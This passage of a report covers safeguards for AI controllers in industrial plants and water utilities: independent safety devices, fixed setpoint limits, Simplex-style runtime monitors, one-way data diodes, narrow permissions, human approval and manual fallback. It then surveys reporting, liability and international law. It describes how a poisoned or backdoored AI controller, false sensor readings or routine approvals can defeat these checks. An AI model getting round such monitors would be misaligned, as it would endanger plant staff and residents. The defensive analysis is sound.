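| Checks against physics | Some measurements the attacker cannot alter | False readings that agree with each other |
| Human approval | Attention and independent information | Plausible recommendations |
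| Manual operation | Enough trained staff | A long outage |

### Protection that never consults the AI

The float switch in the earlier tank example cuts the pump's power when the water lifts it. It receives no messages, so an attacker who controls the AI cannot send it a false water level. A safety instrumented system does a similar job for more complicated hazards, using its own sensors and program.

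CISA and ASD's ACSC write that humans are ultimately responsible for safety. They ask companies to expand their existing safety procedures to cover the ways an AI can fail and how to bypass or replace it. They say language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions because the models may invent answers. Developers also usually build some randomness into these models, so the same question may get different answers, while a safety system has to close the same valve at the same pressure every time. The agencies warn that other kinds of AI may not meet the safety standards that industrial plants require either.

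How independent a safety system is depends on what it is connected to. The Triton attack showed that attackers can reach a safety system and rewrite it. CISA's *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (2026), written with the Departments of War, Energy and State and the FBI, recommends separating safety systems from control systems on the network. If staff find an intruder in the safety network, CISA suggests that shutting down the plant may limit the damage to financial loss. "Zero trust" means that a system gives nobody access merely for being inside the network, and that its designers assume a break-in has already happened. The guide is not specifically about AI, but an AI controller is a good candidate for zero trust.

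The intruder at the Israeli food plant could change the protective limits as well as the setpoints. A limit stored in the same controller as the setpoint adds little protection against someone who has taken over that controller.

Even a fully independent safety device guards only against the hazard it was designed for. A float switch prevents an overflow, but it won't stop an attacker from switching a pump on and off 200 times a day until the motor burns out. Because the float switch works by stopping the pump, someone who controls the AI could also trigger it repeatedly and leave the town short of water without breaking anything. Plants therefore also need to catch bad commands before a safety device has to act.

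### Fixed limits between the AI and the equipment

Michael Hoffman, who wrote the SANS report on AI threats, recommends four software checks between an AI and a controller, Help Net Security reports. The software should reject values outside the equipment's limits, cap how fast a value can change, flag anything outside the normal range, and ask a person to approve changes that affect safety. Control systems already apply the first check to operators' entries.

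Suppose the AI normally keeps a tank 60 percent full, and the checking code accepts setpoints from 50 to 75 percent and changes of at most one percentage point an hour. The code would reject an attacker's order for 95 percent. The attacker could still raise the level to 75 percent, but that would take 15 hours, and at least one new shift of operators would have looked at the screen by then.

Code this simple fits on a page, so an engineer can read all of it and test every case. It should run in the PLC or in a separate device. If it runs on the AI's own server, someone who takes over the server can delete it.

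The December 2025 guidance likewise advises companies to set safe operating bounds for equipment and to decide in advance when poor AI output should trigger a return to conventional automation. CISA and ASD's ACSC add that as a plant gains experience, its software thresholds can shift from setpoints towards anomaly detection, which can spot subtler faults. That shift is sensible for finding worn parts, but giving up the fixed limits would be unwise against a subverted AI, because an anomaly detector is harder to test and may be another learned model.

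Fixed limits can allow dangerous combinations. In the resin factory, 170°C might be safe in a half-full reactor but dangerous in a full one, even though the temperature and the level are each within their limits. Engineers could set every limit for the worst combination, but then the AI would have little room to save energy.

### Runtime assurance

Runtime assurance, also known as the Simplex architecture, monitors where the whole process is heading. It has three parts: the AI, a simple backup controller that engineers have verified, and a monitor. The AI runs the plant as long as the backup could still bring it to a safe state. When the AI's next command might take the process beyond that point, the monitor blocks the command and switches to the backup.

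The hard part is deciding when to switch, since a process doesn't stop at once. Take a small tank that must never rise above 85 percent. It can fill by at most 2 percentage points a minute, the monitor checks it once a minute, and the pump takes two minutes to stop. The monitor has to switch at

switching level = limit − fastest rise × (time between checks + time to stop)

which is 85 − 2 × (1 + 2) = 79 percent. If the level is just under 79 at one check, it can reach 81 by the next and 85 by the time the pump has stopped. A monitor that waited for 85 could let the water reach 91 percent. The price of safety is that the AI can't use the range between 79 and 85. Google accepted a similar cost when it confined its cooling AI to a narrower range than it might have used.

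The method is attractive because this calculation leaves out the AI, so it holds whether a well-trained model, a poisoned one or an attacker with a stolen login is in control. Engineers only have to prove that the backup works, and a rule that stops a pump is much easier to analyse than a neural network.

Google's cooling system and the commercial buildings described earlier used the same idea by returning control to ordinary rules. Their operators do not seem to have published how often this happened or whether anyone tested the handover against a hostile AI.

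Fixed code has also been used to check an AI's proposals in network security. In *Self-Adaptive Multi-Agent LLM-Based Security Pattern Selection for IoT Systems*, Jamshidi, Khomh and colleagues (2026) had language model agents choose how a gateway for internet-connected devices should respond to attacks. The agents could propose combinations of ten measures, such as blocking certain senders or splitting the network. Fixed code then discarded any proposal that included a measure not on the list, contained conflicting measures or needed more memory, time or power than the gateway had. If a plan failed validation, the gateway undid it and used a safe default.

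The researchers replayed recorded attack traffic in two workloads, of 500 and 1,000 decisions. The gateway never activated conflicting measures or exceeded its resources. Letting the system explore more options cut the worst delays by 21.9 percent and the highest energy costs by 23.1 percent.

The code exists to block every invalid plan, so a perfect score is not very surprising. It does show that the separation worked as built on that testbed. Jamshidi and colleagues assume that an attacker can mislead the agents but cannot alter the checking code or the list. The testbed had no pump or reactor, and the fallback was a set of security measures, so the result is only indirect evidence about physical control.

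False readings are a bigger problem for runtime assurance than a hostile AI is. If the level sensor always reads 60 percent, the reading never reaches the point at which the monitor would switch to the backup controller. In Xia's simulated power grid, a fixed safety check approved 95 percent of unsafe requests when the attacker had falsified its data. A check that used four independent meters and a small trial step approved 3 percent, but an attack designed against this improved check raised the figure to 20 percent.

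The method also needs a safe action to fall back on. For a water tank, the safe action is to stop the pump. A distillation column or chemical reactor may have no setting that is always safe, and stopping the flow of coolant could be the worst thing to do. At ENEOS, conventional control had already failed on the part of the column that the AI took over, so the backup was a human operator.

### Letting data out and nothing in

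A plant can also make the AI harder to reach through network separation, which divides the plant into zones with strict rules about what may pass between them. CISA recommends that each zone be able to keep its essential functions running without outside networks, so that the plant can cut a connection during an attack. CISA also cautions that separation is not enough by itself, because people can connect isolated networks or misconfigure the equipment that divides them.

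The strictest way to separate networks is a data diode, hardware that lets data travel in only one direction. Sensor readings can leave the plant, but no command can come back, even if the sender has a valid password. CISA and ASD's ACSC prefer that the plant push the necessary data out to the AI, and that the AI never have a standing connection into the operational technology. Data sent on to the business network should travel one way, through a storage area that logs every transfer.

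This works well for an AI that predicts breakdowns or recommends settings. It doesn't suit a cloud-based AI controller, which has to send commands into the plant. Most of the systems with write access in the SANS survey use a cloud connection, so their owners would have to give up direct control from the cloud. They could move the AI into the plant, or let it advise from outside and have an operator type in the settings, as ENEOS did for six months.

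Outgoing data also remains open to theft. A diode protects the pump from a spy at the vendor, but not the recipe.

An AI inside the plant still needs updates, which somebody has to carry in. Compromised USB drives, engineering laptops and similar media were an entry point for 24 percent of respondents to the SANS survey on AI threats, up from 15 percent a year earlier. Over the same period, security for these devices fell from fourth to seventh among respondents' budget priorities. CISA advises companies to check the digital signature on incoming files and, where possible, to open them first in an isolated test environment. A signature identifies who supplied the file but doesn't show whether the supplier trained the model on clean data.

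A plant can limit the harm from a bad update by treating a new model as an engineering change. CISA recommends that engineers, safety staff and operators review every change, and that the plant make a full backup immediately before and after it. The December guidance also recommends testing the AI on separate equipment, ideally with real controllers attached, before it enters production. A backdoor with a rare trigger could pass the review and tests, but staff could then restore the earlier model from the backup.

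### What the AI's account may touch

If the AI must send commands, its account can still have narrow permissions. CISA recommends separate read and write permissions for individual data points inside a PLC. The water company's AI might be allowed to read 200 values but write only one, the clearwell's setpoint. Changing the upper and lower limits for that setpoint would require a different account, so stealing the AI's login would not be enough to change them.

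Other parts of the zero-trust guide fit people better than machines. CISA recommends "just-in-time" access, which opens an account briefly when someone needs it, and notes that companies often use it to limit vendors to agreed maintenance windows. An AI that adjusts a pump every few minutes needs access all day, but its vendor and the engineer who retrains it do not, so the company can at least keep their accounts closed most of the time. Anyone connecting from outside should have to pass through one closely watched computer and prove their identity in two ways.

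The one exception CISA insists on is that operators must always have emergency access, through special accounts that expire quickly and log all activity. A plant that locks out its own staff along with a subverted AI makes matters worse.

Old equipment is the main obstacle. Most OT networks cannot check who sent a command, and many older controllers cannot distinguish a permitted account from any other. In a survey of more than 1,600 security and operations leaders by Palo Alto Networks, which sells security products, 42 percent called equipment they could not patch their biggest cybersecurity risk (Help Net Security, *Even with OT network visibility, critical infrastructure operators struggle with legacy equipment*, 2026).

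For such equipment, CISA recommends external protection, such as a gateway in front of an old PLC that can check permissions and block known attacks the PLC itself would accept. Where a plant can secure messages, CISA usually prioritises digital signatures over encryption, because equipment can still read a signed but unencrypted message if its certificate expires, and the process can continue. A signature would prove that a command came from the AI, but this doesn't help if an attacker has subverted the AI itself.

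### Checking the readings against physics

Limits, monitors and operators all fail if they rely on false measurements, so a plant also needs a way to detect false readings. CISA distinguishes baseline-based detection, which learns what normal operation looks like and reports deviations, from specification-based detection, which starts from a description of what the plant can validly do. A specification-based detector can flag a tank level that rises while the inlet pump is off and the drain is open, even if no historical record contains that situation.

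The specification is harder to poison than a baseline, because it doesn't come from data that an attacker may have altered. But engineers who know the process have to write it. A baseline requires less knowledge of the process but takes longer to build. It has to include unusual conditions such as start-up and cleaning, or it will flag each one as an attack. Both methods may miss consistent false readings, which is why protected measurements matter.

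Staff may be the cheapest source of independent measurements. CISA and ASD's ACSC suggest training them to check an AI's output against alternative sources, including vibration or temperature sensors, voltage readings and their own senses. An operator standing next to an overfull tank can see the problem without knowing how an attacker altered the display.

The agencies also tell companies to compare the number of false alarms with the number of real problems. Suppose a detector checks the plant every minute and is wrong once in a thousand checks. It makes 525,600 checks a year and raises about 526 false alarms, or ten a week. If it also catches the only real attack that year, 526 of its 527 alarms are false. Staff who have already investigated hundreds of false alarms may not look closely at the next alarm.

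### Asking a person first

The December guidance recommends keeping a human in the loop, especially for critical operations. Where an AI actively changes control logic, CISA and ASD's ACSC suggest using safety thresholds, other sensors or a change in the plant's state to decide when a person must step in.

Asking an operator to approve every decision quickly becomes impractical. K-water's models run every one to five minutes, or 288 to 1,440 times a day. At 30 seconds each, approvals would take an operator between 2.4 and 12 hours a day. Google removed this kind of work after its data-centre staff complained about it.

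Operators can also start approving the AI's recommendations out of habit. The guidance doesn't discuss this directly, but it warns that heavy reliance on AI reduces oversight and awareness of what the plant is doing. An operator who has accepted 5,000 good recommendations has little reason to expect the next one to be sabotage. An attacker who controls the AI can wait until approval is routine, then have the AI recommend something only slightly unusual.

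Hoffman's advice to reserve human sign-off for safety-related changes is more realistic than requiring it for every change. With fewer requests, operators have more time to check each one and can treat a request as a sign that something unusual is happening. They also need information that didn't come from the AI. Otherwise, an attacker who controls the AI can decide what they see when they approve a change.

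Attackers can also imitate the approver. One in five respondents to the SANS survey on AI threats had encountered deepfakes aimed at site staff. Help Net Security notes that plant staff often approve field changes and late-night remote access by phone or radio once they recognise the caller's voice.

### Running the plant by hand

If other defences fail, staff can disconnect the AI. CISA and ASD's ACSC want every process that uses AI to be able to return to conventional automation or manual control, and they want operators, not vendors, to decide when to switch AI features off. They also recommend written procedures for AI failures and training to maintain staff's manual skills.

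Few companies are sure they could run safely by hand for long. The best evidence is SANS Institute's *SANS 2026 State of ICS/OT Security Survey Insights* (2026). Help Net Security's *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack, but their engineers aren't so sure* (2026) reports that only 15 percent of the 696 practitioners SANS surveyed said their critical processes could sustain safe production by hand for more than 48 hours. Another 34 percent said they were partially capable, and 40 percent didn't know.

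Their security chiefs were much more optimistic. All of those who answered expected the plant to keep running if the company's IT were completely compromised, 62 percent of them by switching temporarily to manual controls. This was a smaller sample and a different question, so the answers aren't directly comparable. But only 58 percent of the chiefs' companies required the plant managers, engineers and operators who would do the work to attend exercises, while 83 percent required the IT security team to attend.

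The 15 percent figure is for a harder situation than losing an AI. SANS asked about running without central control systems such as SCADA, but a plant that disconnects its AI normally keeps its operator screens and PID loops. The figure also comes from practitioners' self-assessment, and they may underrate their colleagues. In July 2026 several small American towns lost their automatic water controls and kept supplying water by hand, though a waterworks with a few pumps may be easier to run by hand than a refinery.

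Testing recovery plans seems to help, though the evidence is again companies' own estimates. Among companies that test their plans at least once a year and fully include OT in them, 46 percent said they could restore their most critical site within a day, compared with 27 percent of all respondents.

If a company uses AI because it can't find operators, it will have fewer people to take over when it has to switch the AI off. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *OT Incidents Hit a Third of Industrial Organizations, SANS Finds* (2026), 68 percent of organisations said that losing one or two key people would delay or seriously endanger their security work and response to incidents. A third are deploying AI or automation to make up for possible staff shortages.

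### AI on the defenders' side

Defenders mostly use AI to watch networks. In the survey sponsored by Nozomi Networks, 33.8 percent of respondents used it to detect threats and 31.5 percent to monitor OT networks for anomalies. Only 5 percent had AI agents in production for OT security. These figures only measure adoption, and there are few good measurements of how well the tools work in plants.

The closest field figure comes from the SANS survey of practitioners, in which dedicated OT detection platforms caught 38 percent of the year's incidents, more than any other method. Help Net Security doesn't separate platforms that use AI from those that don't. Overall, companies noticed 41 percent of incidents within 24 hours, down from more than half in 2025, although SANS Institute's *New SANS Report Warns of Rising Gap Between Fast Detection and Slow Recovery* (2025) put that year's share at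 "nearly half". In the separate survey on AI threats, only 18 percent of respondents were very confident that their tools could detect and respond to an attack that used AI.

Defences have had mixed results in the laboratory. Xia's language model agents usually caught false data by checking independent meters, but in a 2017 experiment that Cary and Cebul describe, a neural network generated false readings that got past an intrusion detector. A defensive model can find patterns that fixed rules miss, but an attacker who can practise against a copy of the model may learn what it fails to detect.

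Many plants lack the data that any detector needs. SecureWorld's *OT/ICS Report*, which summarises Dragos's annual findings, reports that under 10 percent of OT networks worldwide have monitoring. Of the incidents Dragos handled in 2025, 30 percent began when someone suspected that something was wrong, and in most of those cases nobody had recorded the network data that could have confirmed an attack.

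Some companies want automation to respond to incidents as well. In the Palo Alto Networks survey, 15 percent already used it to contain incidents within minutes, and 51 percent wanted to do so within a year. A quick response helps against a fast attacker, but a defensive AI that can isolate equipment is another system an attacker could subvert. False readings might cause it to cut off a healthy controller. CISA warns that automatic blocking in OT needs careful limits because it can interfere with operators or safety. The arrangement that Jamshidi and colleagues tested, in which AI proposes actions and fixed code decides whether to allow them, would also suit automated response.

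### What a small utility can afford

Many of these defences need a security specialist, which a town waterworks may not have. In November 2026 an industry group, the Operational Technology Cybersecurity Coalition, published 18 recommendations, including more money for operators with few resources and protection for equipment that nobody can patch. The IT Nerd's *New report urges stronger OT security* (2026) quotes John Strand, who owns a security company, calling the advice great but 15 or 20 years late. He also said that some old systems can't even be isolated without serious disruption.

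CISA maintains Malcolm, a free network monitoring tool that can parse common industrial protocols, but someone still has to install it and read its output. CISA also acknowledges that specialised inventory tools for every part of an operational technology (OT) network may cost too much.

Strand's objection applies mainly to defences that require rebuilding a network. Those at the top of the table are often cheaper. A float switch needs occasional testing but no software updates, and a small program that rejects dangerous setpoints needs an engineer for a few days rather than a round-the-clock security team.

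A small utility can also decline to give the AI control. CISA and ASD's ACSC advise every company to ask first whether established technology would do the job. If a PID loop already keeps the treated-water tank at three metres, an AI that only recommends pump schedules may save much of the energy that an AI in control would save, and an operator can ignore its recommendations for a week without interrupting the water supply.

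## What do the law and regulators require?

A water company can legally ignore much of this advice, because CISA and ASD's ACSC issued their principles for AI in industrial plants as voluntary guidance. The company's legal duties depend on where it operates and what an intruder does.

Suppose a water company serves 200,000 people and uses an AI controller that runs in its vendor's cloud. In March an intruder breaks into the vendor's service and copies three years of pump readings, the network diagram and the control programs. In May the intruder returns and uses the stolen information to wreck three pumps, and part of the city loses water pressure for a day. The theft and the damage are both crimes in the EU and the US, but other laws treat them very differently.

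### Whom must the company tell?

The best-known reporting duty concerns personal data. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a company must notify the data protection authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of a personal data breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put people's rights at risk. The US has no general federal equivalent, but every state has its own breach law, which usually covers names combined with details such as bank account numbers.

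The March theft may trigger none of these laws, because pump readings and network diagrams describe equipment, not people. That changes if the AI also learned from household water meters, since hourly readings linked to an address can show when the residents are away. Wrecking the pumps does not count as a personal data breach.

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2022/2555* (2022), usually called NIS2, fills much of this gap. It applies mainly to medium-sized and large organisations in sectors such as drinking water and energy, and it covers services as well as data. According to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, an organisation must report an event that has caused or could cause severe operational disruption or financial loss, or damage to others. If staff discover the attack on the pumps at 9 a.m. on a Monday, the organisation must send the authorities an early warning by 9 a.m. on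 Tuesday and a fuller notification by 9 a.m. on Thursday. A final report follows within a month.

Whether the company must also report the theft depends on the meaning of "could cause". The company might argue that copying files disrupts nothing, but that argument would be weak if the intruder still had a login that could change setpoints.

The US Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) in 2022. The US Code's *Required reporting of certain cyber incidents* gives covered organisations 72 hours to report a serious incident once they reasonably believe it has happened, and 24 hours to report a ransom payment. These duties start only on dates that CISA sets in a final rule.

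CISA proposed the rule in April 2024 and had 18 months to finish it, but did not send the final version to the White House for review until 1 October 2026. It was still there on 11 November, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form as CIRCIA Rule Awaits White House* (2026). The National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026) forecasts that it will take effect in early 2027.

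In a summary of its proposal, CISA (2024) lists four effects that would make an incident reportable:

- a substantial loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability
- a serious impact on the safety and resilience of operational systems
- disruption of the organisation's business or services
- unauthorised access through a compromised cloud provider or supply chain

The May attack would clearly qualify. The March theft probably would too, because the intruder came in through the vendor's cloud, and access to any non-public information by that route is enough. If the intruder had instead stolen a password from the water company, the company would have to judge whether the loss of confidentiality was "substantial". CISA's examples include the deliberate theft of sensitive data.

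Unlike NIS2, the American proposal excludes near misses. A company might not have to report an intruder who came within minutes of wrecking its pumps but did not copy or change anything important.

| Rule | Does the March theft trigger it? | Does the May damage trigger it? | Deadline | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Only if the files contain personal data | No | 72 hours | In force |
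| NIS2 | If it could cause severe disruption, loss or damage | Yes | 24 hours, 72 hours and one month | In force, but not every member state has adopted it |
| CIRCIA, as proposed | Probably | Yes | 72 hours | Not yet in effect |

All these deadlines start when the company recognises what has happened. If staff blame the failed pumps on worn bearings, nobody has to report anything. CIRCIA will also require companies to preserve data about an incident, which would help later investigators.

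### Gaps in the reporting rules

CISA estimated that its proposed CIRCIA reporting rule would cover about 316,000 organisations, according to Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer* (2026). A CISA chart (2024) lists among them water systems that serve more than 3,300 people, and companies that sell, make or integrate operational technology (OT). The vendor or integrator of an AI controller might therefore have to report its own incidents.

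Enforcement would be weaker for many waterworks. If a company doesn't report, CISA can ask for information, then issue a subpoena and have the Attorney General take the company to court. But the enforcement section of the U.S. Code excludes state and local government bodies, and many American water systems belong to towns. The section that creates the duty to report has no such exclusion, so a town's utility might have a duty that CISA cannot enforce. AMWA, an association of large public water utilities, reports that the sector has asked CISA to confirm that publicly owned systems are exempt.

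At CISA's public meetings in 2026, companies also warned that a broad definition could overwhelm the agency with reports of minor events. Small organisations feared having to write reports while still fighting off attacks. Both concerns are reasonable, but late reporting leaves the next town without a warning, and the attackers of July 2026 hit utilities in at least a dozen states. Congress addressed another fear by barring governments, with a narrow exception, from penalising a company using information obtained solely from its report.

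The EU's NIS2 directive is in force, but the EU has struggled to apply it. Member states had until 17 October 2024 to write it into national law. The Irish Times' *Ireland facing €2.8m penalty plus daily fines for failing to adopt EU* (2026) reported in August that the European Commission had taken Ireland, Spain, France and the Netherlands to the EU's highest court for failing to adopt the rules. The Netherlands has since adopted them, according to TechCentral.ie's *Ireland faces EU financial sanctions over NIS2 delay*.

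The European Court of Auditors found in September 2026 that governments tell each other too little of what companies report, according to Alliancy's *La Cour des comptes européenne épingle le silence des États membres*. No government had officially reported a cross-border incident since the EU set up its system for handling them, although ENISA had spotted some. A water company in one country may therefore not hear that an intruder has just wrecked the same type of pump in another.

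### When is the AI controller "high-risk"?

The reporting rules apply after something has gone wrong, but the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets rules beforehand for how companies build and use certain AI systems. It treats an AI system as high-risk if its maker intends it as a "safety component" in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity, in road traffic, or in critical digital infrastructure. Chemical plants and food warehouses are not on that list, so an AI like the one on ENEOS's distillation column would have to qualify as high-risk another way, for example as part of a machine whose safety EU law already regulates.

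The 2024 text defines a safety component as one that performs a safety function, or whose failure or malfunction endangers people's health and safety or property. An AI that monitors water pressure and shuts a valve before a pipe bursts performs a safety function. An AI that chooses pump speeds to save electricity doesn't, but its malfunction could damage property by ruining pumps.

A vendor could argue that the second AI is not high-risk, because the Act's introductory notes describe safety components in infrastructure as systems that directly protect the infrastructure or the people around it but are not needed for it to operate. A regulator could answer that the definition also covers components whose malfunction is dangerous, and that introductory notes only help to interpret the law. The regulator's reading seems stronger for an AI that can damage equipment, but there is still some doubt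 about how much energy-saving software the Act covers.

Article 15 requires high-risk systems to resist outsiders' attempts to change their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, the systems must have measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning, tampering with ready-made model components, inputs designed to cause model errors, and attacks on confidentiality. The article also covers systems that keep learning in use, whose biased outputs could become training data.

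These duties cover most of the ways to subvert an AI controller, but they are general. Article 15 sets no maximum success rate for attacks and doesn't require specific safeguards such as a float switch. Its wording also doesn't clearly cover false sensor readings, because the model may respond correctly to the false tank level it receives. The broader duty to resist interference with the system's outputs could still apply, depending on whether the intruder exploited a weakness in the AI system or only in a sensor outside it.

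None of this would help the water company in 2026. The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August, but an amending law called the Digital Omnibus entered into force six days earlier. It postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as water supply and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, The National Law Review reported in July. Under the 2024 text, the rules generally don't cover a system already in service when they start to apply, unless its design later changes significantly. An AI controller installed in 2026 could therefore run for years without having to meet Article 15.

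### What equipment makers must do

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act applies to makers of products that contain software or connect to a network, including PLCs and many sensors. From 11 December 2027, the products they sell must have secure default settings and no known exploitable flaws. They must also provide security updates for as long as they expect customers to use the product, normally at least five years. Many of the devices in recent attacks would probably have failed these requirements. For example, some of the targeted Siemens controllers still had their default logins.

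The duty to report started earlier, on 11 September 2026. Once a manufacturer learns that someone is actively exploiting a flaw in its product, it has 24 hours to warn the authorities and 72 hours to give details. This duty covers products already on the market, but the design requirements apply to older products only if someone substantially modifies them. Since OT components often last 10 to 15 years, insecure controllers will remain in use into the 2040s.

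The Act covers a cloud service that forms part of a product if the product needs the service to perform one of its functions. It would cover the water company's cloud-based AI if the vendor sold the AI with a control device that depends on it. A vendor that only provides an online service could fall outside the Act, although NIS2 applies to many cloud providers.

### Who is responsible for the wrecked pumps?

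Four companies may have contributed to the damage in May. The AI vendor trained the model, a cloud company hosted it, an equipment maker supplied the PLC, and an integrator connected the model to the PLC. Suppose the integrator gave the AI's account permission to change the pumps' protective limits as well as their speed. The model and the PLC may then both have worked as designed while the intruder used them to destroy the pumps.

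| Party | Main duties under EU law | What remains unsettled |
|---|---|---|
| Water company | Secure its systems, manage supplier risks and report incidents; if the AI is high-risk, oversee it and keep its logs | How far it may rely on the vendor's assurances |
| AI vendor | If the AI is high-risk, meet Article 15 and document how to use the system safely | Whether an energy-saving controller is high-risk |
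| Equipment maker | Sell secure products, fix flaws and report exploited ones | Who protects older equipment |
| Integrator | No separate role in the AI Act; takes on the vendor's duties if it rebrands or substantially modifies a high-risk system | Who checks what the combined system can do |

The water company has the broadest duty. NIS2 holds the company's managers accountable for security, and the measures it requires include supply-chain security. Eduverse's *Cybersecurity risk-management measures and reporting obligations* notes that this requirement extends the directive's effect to suppliers it does not regulate directly. The company may have to demand security terms that a large AI vendor has little reason to accept from a small customer.

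The integrator's role is the least clear because, as Help Net Security reported, often nobody documents what the combined system can do. The AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to agree in writing with its component suppliers on the information and access it needs. This requirement helps only if one company accepts that it is the provider of the whole system.

No rule fully settles who pays for the damage. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers software, including AI, sold after 9 December 2026. A resident whose cellar flooded could claim compensation from the maker of a defective AI, even if an attacker also helped cause the flood. The directive excludes property used only for business, so the water company could not claim for its pumps. In 2025 the European Commission dropped a separate proposal on liability for AI.

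The water company would therefore have to rely on its contracts, its insurance and national law, or in the US, largely on contracts and state law. The law firm Pillsbury points out that the agencies' voluntary principles do not explain how to allocate liability either. A contract signed before the AI starts operating could at least state who sets the AI's permissions, who may change them and who pays if they are too broad.

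### If a foreign state sent the intruder

No treaty bans peacetime espionage in general, and most states practise it. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), which 19 experts wrote at the invitation of a NATO-accredited centre in Estonia, concludes that cyber espionage by a state does not in itself violate international law, although the way the state carries it out might. The manual is influential but does not bind states. By its reasoning, the March theft probably broke no international rule, though the spy could go to prison under national law.

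Some states would object even to the theft. France stated in 2019 that a state's unauthorised entry into French systems may violate its sovereignty, but the British Attorney General said in 2018 that he could find no specific rule of that kind for cyber operations beyond the ban on intervening in another state's affairs.

The May sabotage is more serious because it caused physical damage. Three legal terms matter here, and each has different consequences:

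- **Use of force:** The United Nations Charter prohibits it between states. The *Tallinn Manual* applies the term to a cyber operation whose scale and effects are comparable to those of a conventional use of force.
- **Armed attack:** This allows the victim to use force in self-defence. The International Court of Justice reserves the term for the gravest uses of force, but the United States considers any unlawful use of force sufficient.
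- **Attack:** In the law of armed conflict, which applies only during a war, this word triggers rules that protect civilians. The manual defines a cyber attack as an operation reasonably expected to cause injury, death, damage or destruction.

During a war, wrecking three pumps would fit the manual's definition of an attack. In peacetime, it's less certain that wrecking them would count as a use of force, because states haven't agreed on a minimum amount of damage. Some of the manual's experts thought Stuxnet had reached the higher level of an armed attack, but Stuxnet destroyed far more equipment.

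### A pump that stops without breaking

Now suppose that the two states are at war and the intruder locks the water company's controllers in May without breaking the pumps. The city has no water for two days, until engineers reload the control programs. Most of the manual's experts accepted that a loss of function can count as damage, but they disagreed about when it does. The majority counted a loss if the repair required replacing physical parts, and some of them would also have counted one that required reinstalling the operating system.

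States are divided too. Israel's deputy attorney general said in 2020 that loss of function alone does not amount to an attack. France considers it an attack if the equipment stops providing its service, even temporarily. France would therefore treat the loss of the water supply as an attack, while Israel would do so only if the attacker expected it to cause injury or physical damage.

*The End of the Gray Zone* (Bahrami, Chang et al., 2026), a policy paper on cyber conflict, describes a similar imbalance in how strategists count effects. They class a six-hour blackout as "disruption" and a destroyed substation as "damage". The paper predicts that AI will let attackers strike faster than victims can recover, so effects that could in theory be reversed would become permanent in practice. That would strengthen the case for the French position. But there is no evidence that AI was used in the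 attacks known to have had physical effects, so the prediction doesn't yet describe how states fight.

Drinking water has extra protection in wartime. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions forbids disabling drinking water installations to deny civilians water, even if nothing is physically damaged. The United States, Israel and Iran have not ratified the protocol, but the International Committee of the Red Cross considers this rule binding on all states.

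### Proving which state did it

A victim also has to show that a state was responsible. If the intruder belonged to the state's army or intelligence service, the state is responsible for the intruder's actions. France blamed the supermarket attack on a unit of Iran's Revolutionary Guards, which are part of the Iranian state. If France is right, it does not have to show who controlled the hackers.

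It is harder to hold a state responsible for what private hackers do. The state is responsible if they acted on its instructions or under its direction or control, but courts have applied different tests of control. The International Court of Justice requires effective control of the particular operation, so giving hackers money and software may not be enough. In a war crimes case, the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted a looser test, overall control of an organised armed group.

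Governments also disagree about how much evidence they should publish when they accuse another state. In a 2015 UN report, experts from 20 countries, including the US, China and Russia, agreed that accusations against states should be substantiated. The US, the UK and France say that international law does not oblige them to reveal their evidence, which could expose how their intelligence agencies work. Outsiders might want to see the evidence because investigators can disagree, as CERT Polska and two security companies did when they blamed different groups for the Polish energy attacks.

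### The Coalition's proposals

The Operational Technology Cybersecurity Coalition wants the US government to do more before an attack. Honeywell, Claroty, Forescout, Nozomi Networks and Tenable, which all sell industrial equipment or security products, founded the group in 2022. *The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, published on 17 November 2026 and summarised by The IT Nerd, contains the group's 18 recommendations.

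The Coalition calls for money for small utilities, protection for equipment that nobody can patch, and stronger requirements for makers to build security into their products. It also wants policymakers to prioritize keeping essential services running during an attack, and AI developers, government agencies and plant operators to cooperate more closely. It cites the SANS finding that few plants could run by hand for long as a reason to prioritize keeping services running.

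Some of these measures would benefit the Coalition's members, since public money for small utilities could pay for their products. That doesn't make the advice wrong, and the recent attacks on poorly protected controllers support the case for stronger design requirements, which would also impose costs on members that make equipment.

John Strand, the security company owner who called the advice great but late, also objects that experts often write such recommendations "in a vacuum". He argues that it's easy to tell a utility to replace an old controller, but taking the controller offline could interrupt the water supply. His objection is strongest against a rule with a short deadline and no funding, and weaker against design requirements for new products, which don't require anyone to shut down a working plant.

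In October the Coalition had made a narrower proposal, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OT Coalition Urges CISA to Mandate Federal OT Security*. The Coalition asked CISA to set binding minimum requirements for OT in federal civilian agencies, which use OT in more than 8,000 buildings. Government auditors had just found that, two years after the deadline, only seven of 22 agencies had fully met the requirements for listing their networked devices.

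John Gallagher of Viakoo, which sells software for updating such devices, objected that the October proposal did not call for patching or firmware updates. Louis Eichenbaum of ColorTokens, which sells network separation, replied that many industrial devices cannot be patched quickly and that agencies should limit how far an intruder can move. Each recommends what his company sells, but a plant could do both. CISA's directive would not bind private or local operators, so it would affect the water company only if vendors began to offer everyone the safer version of their products made for federal agencies.
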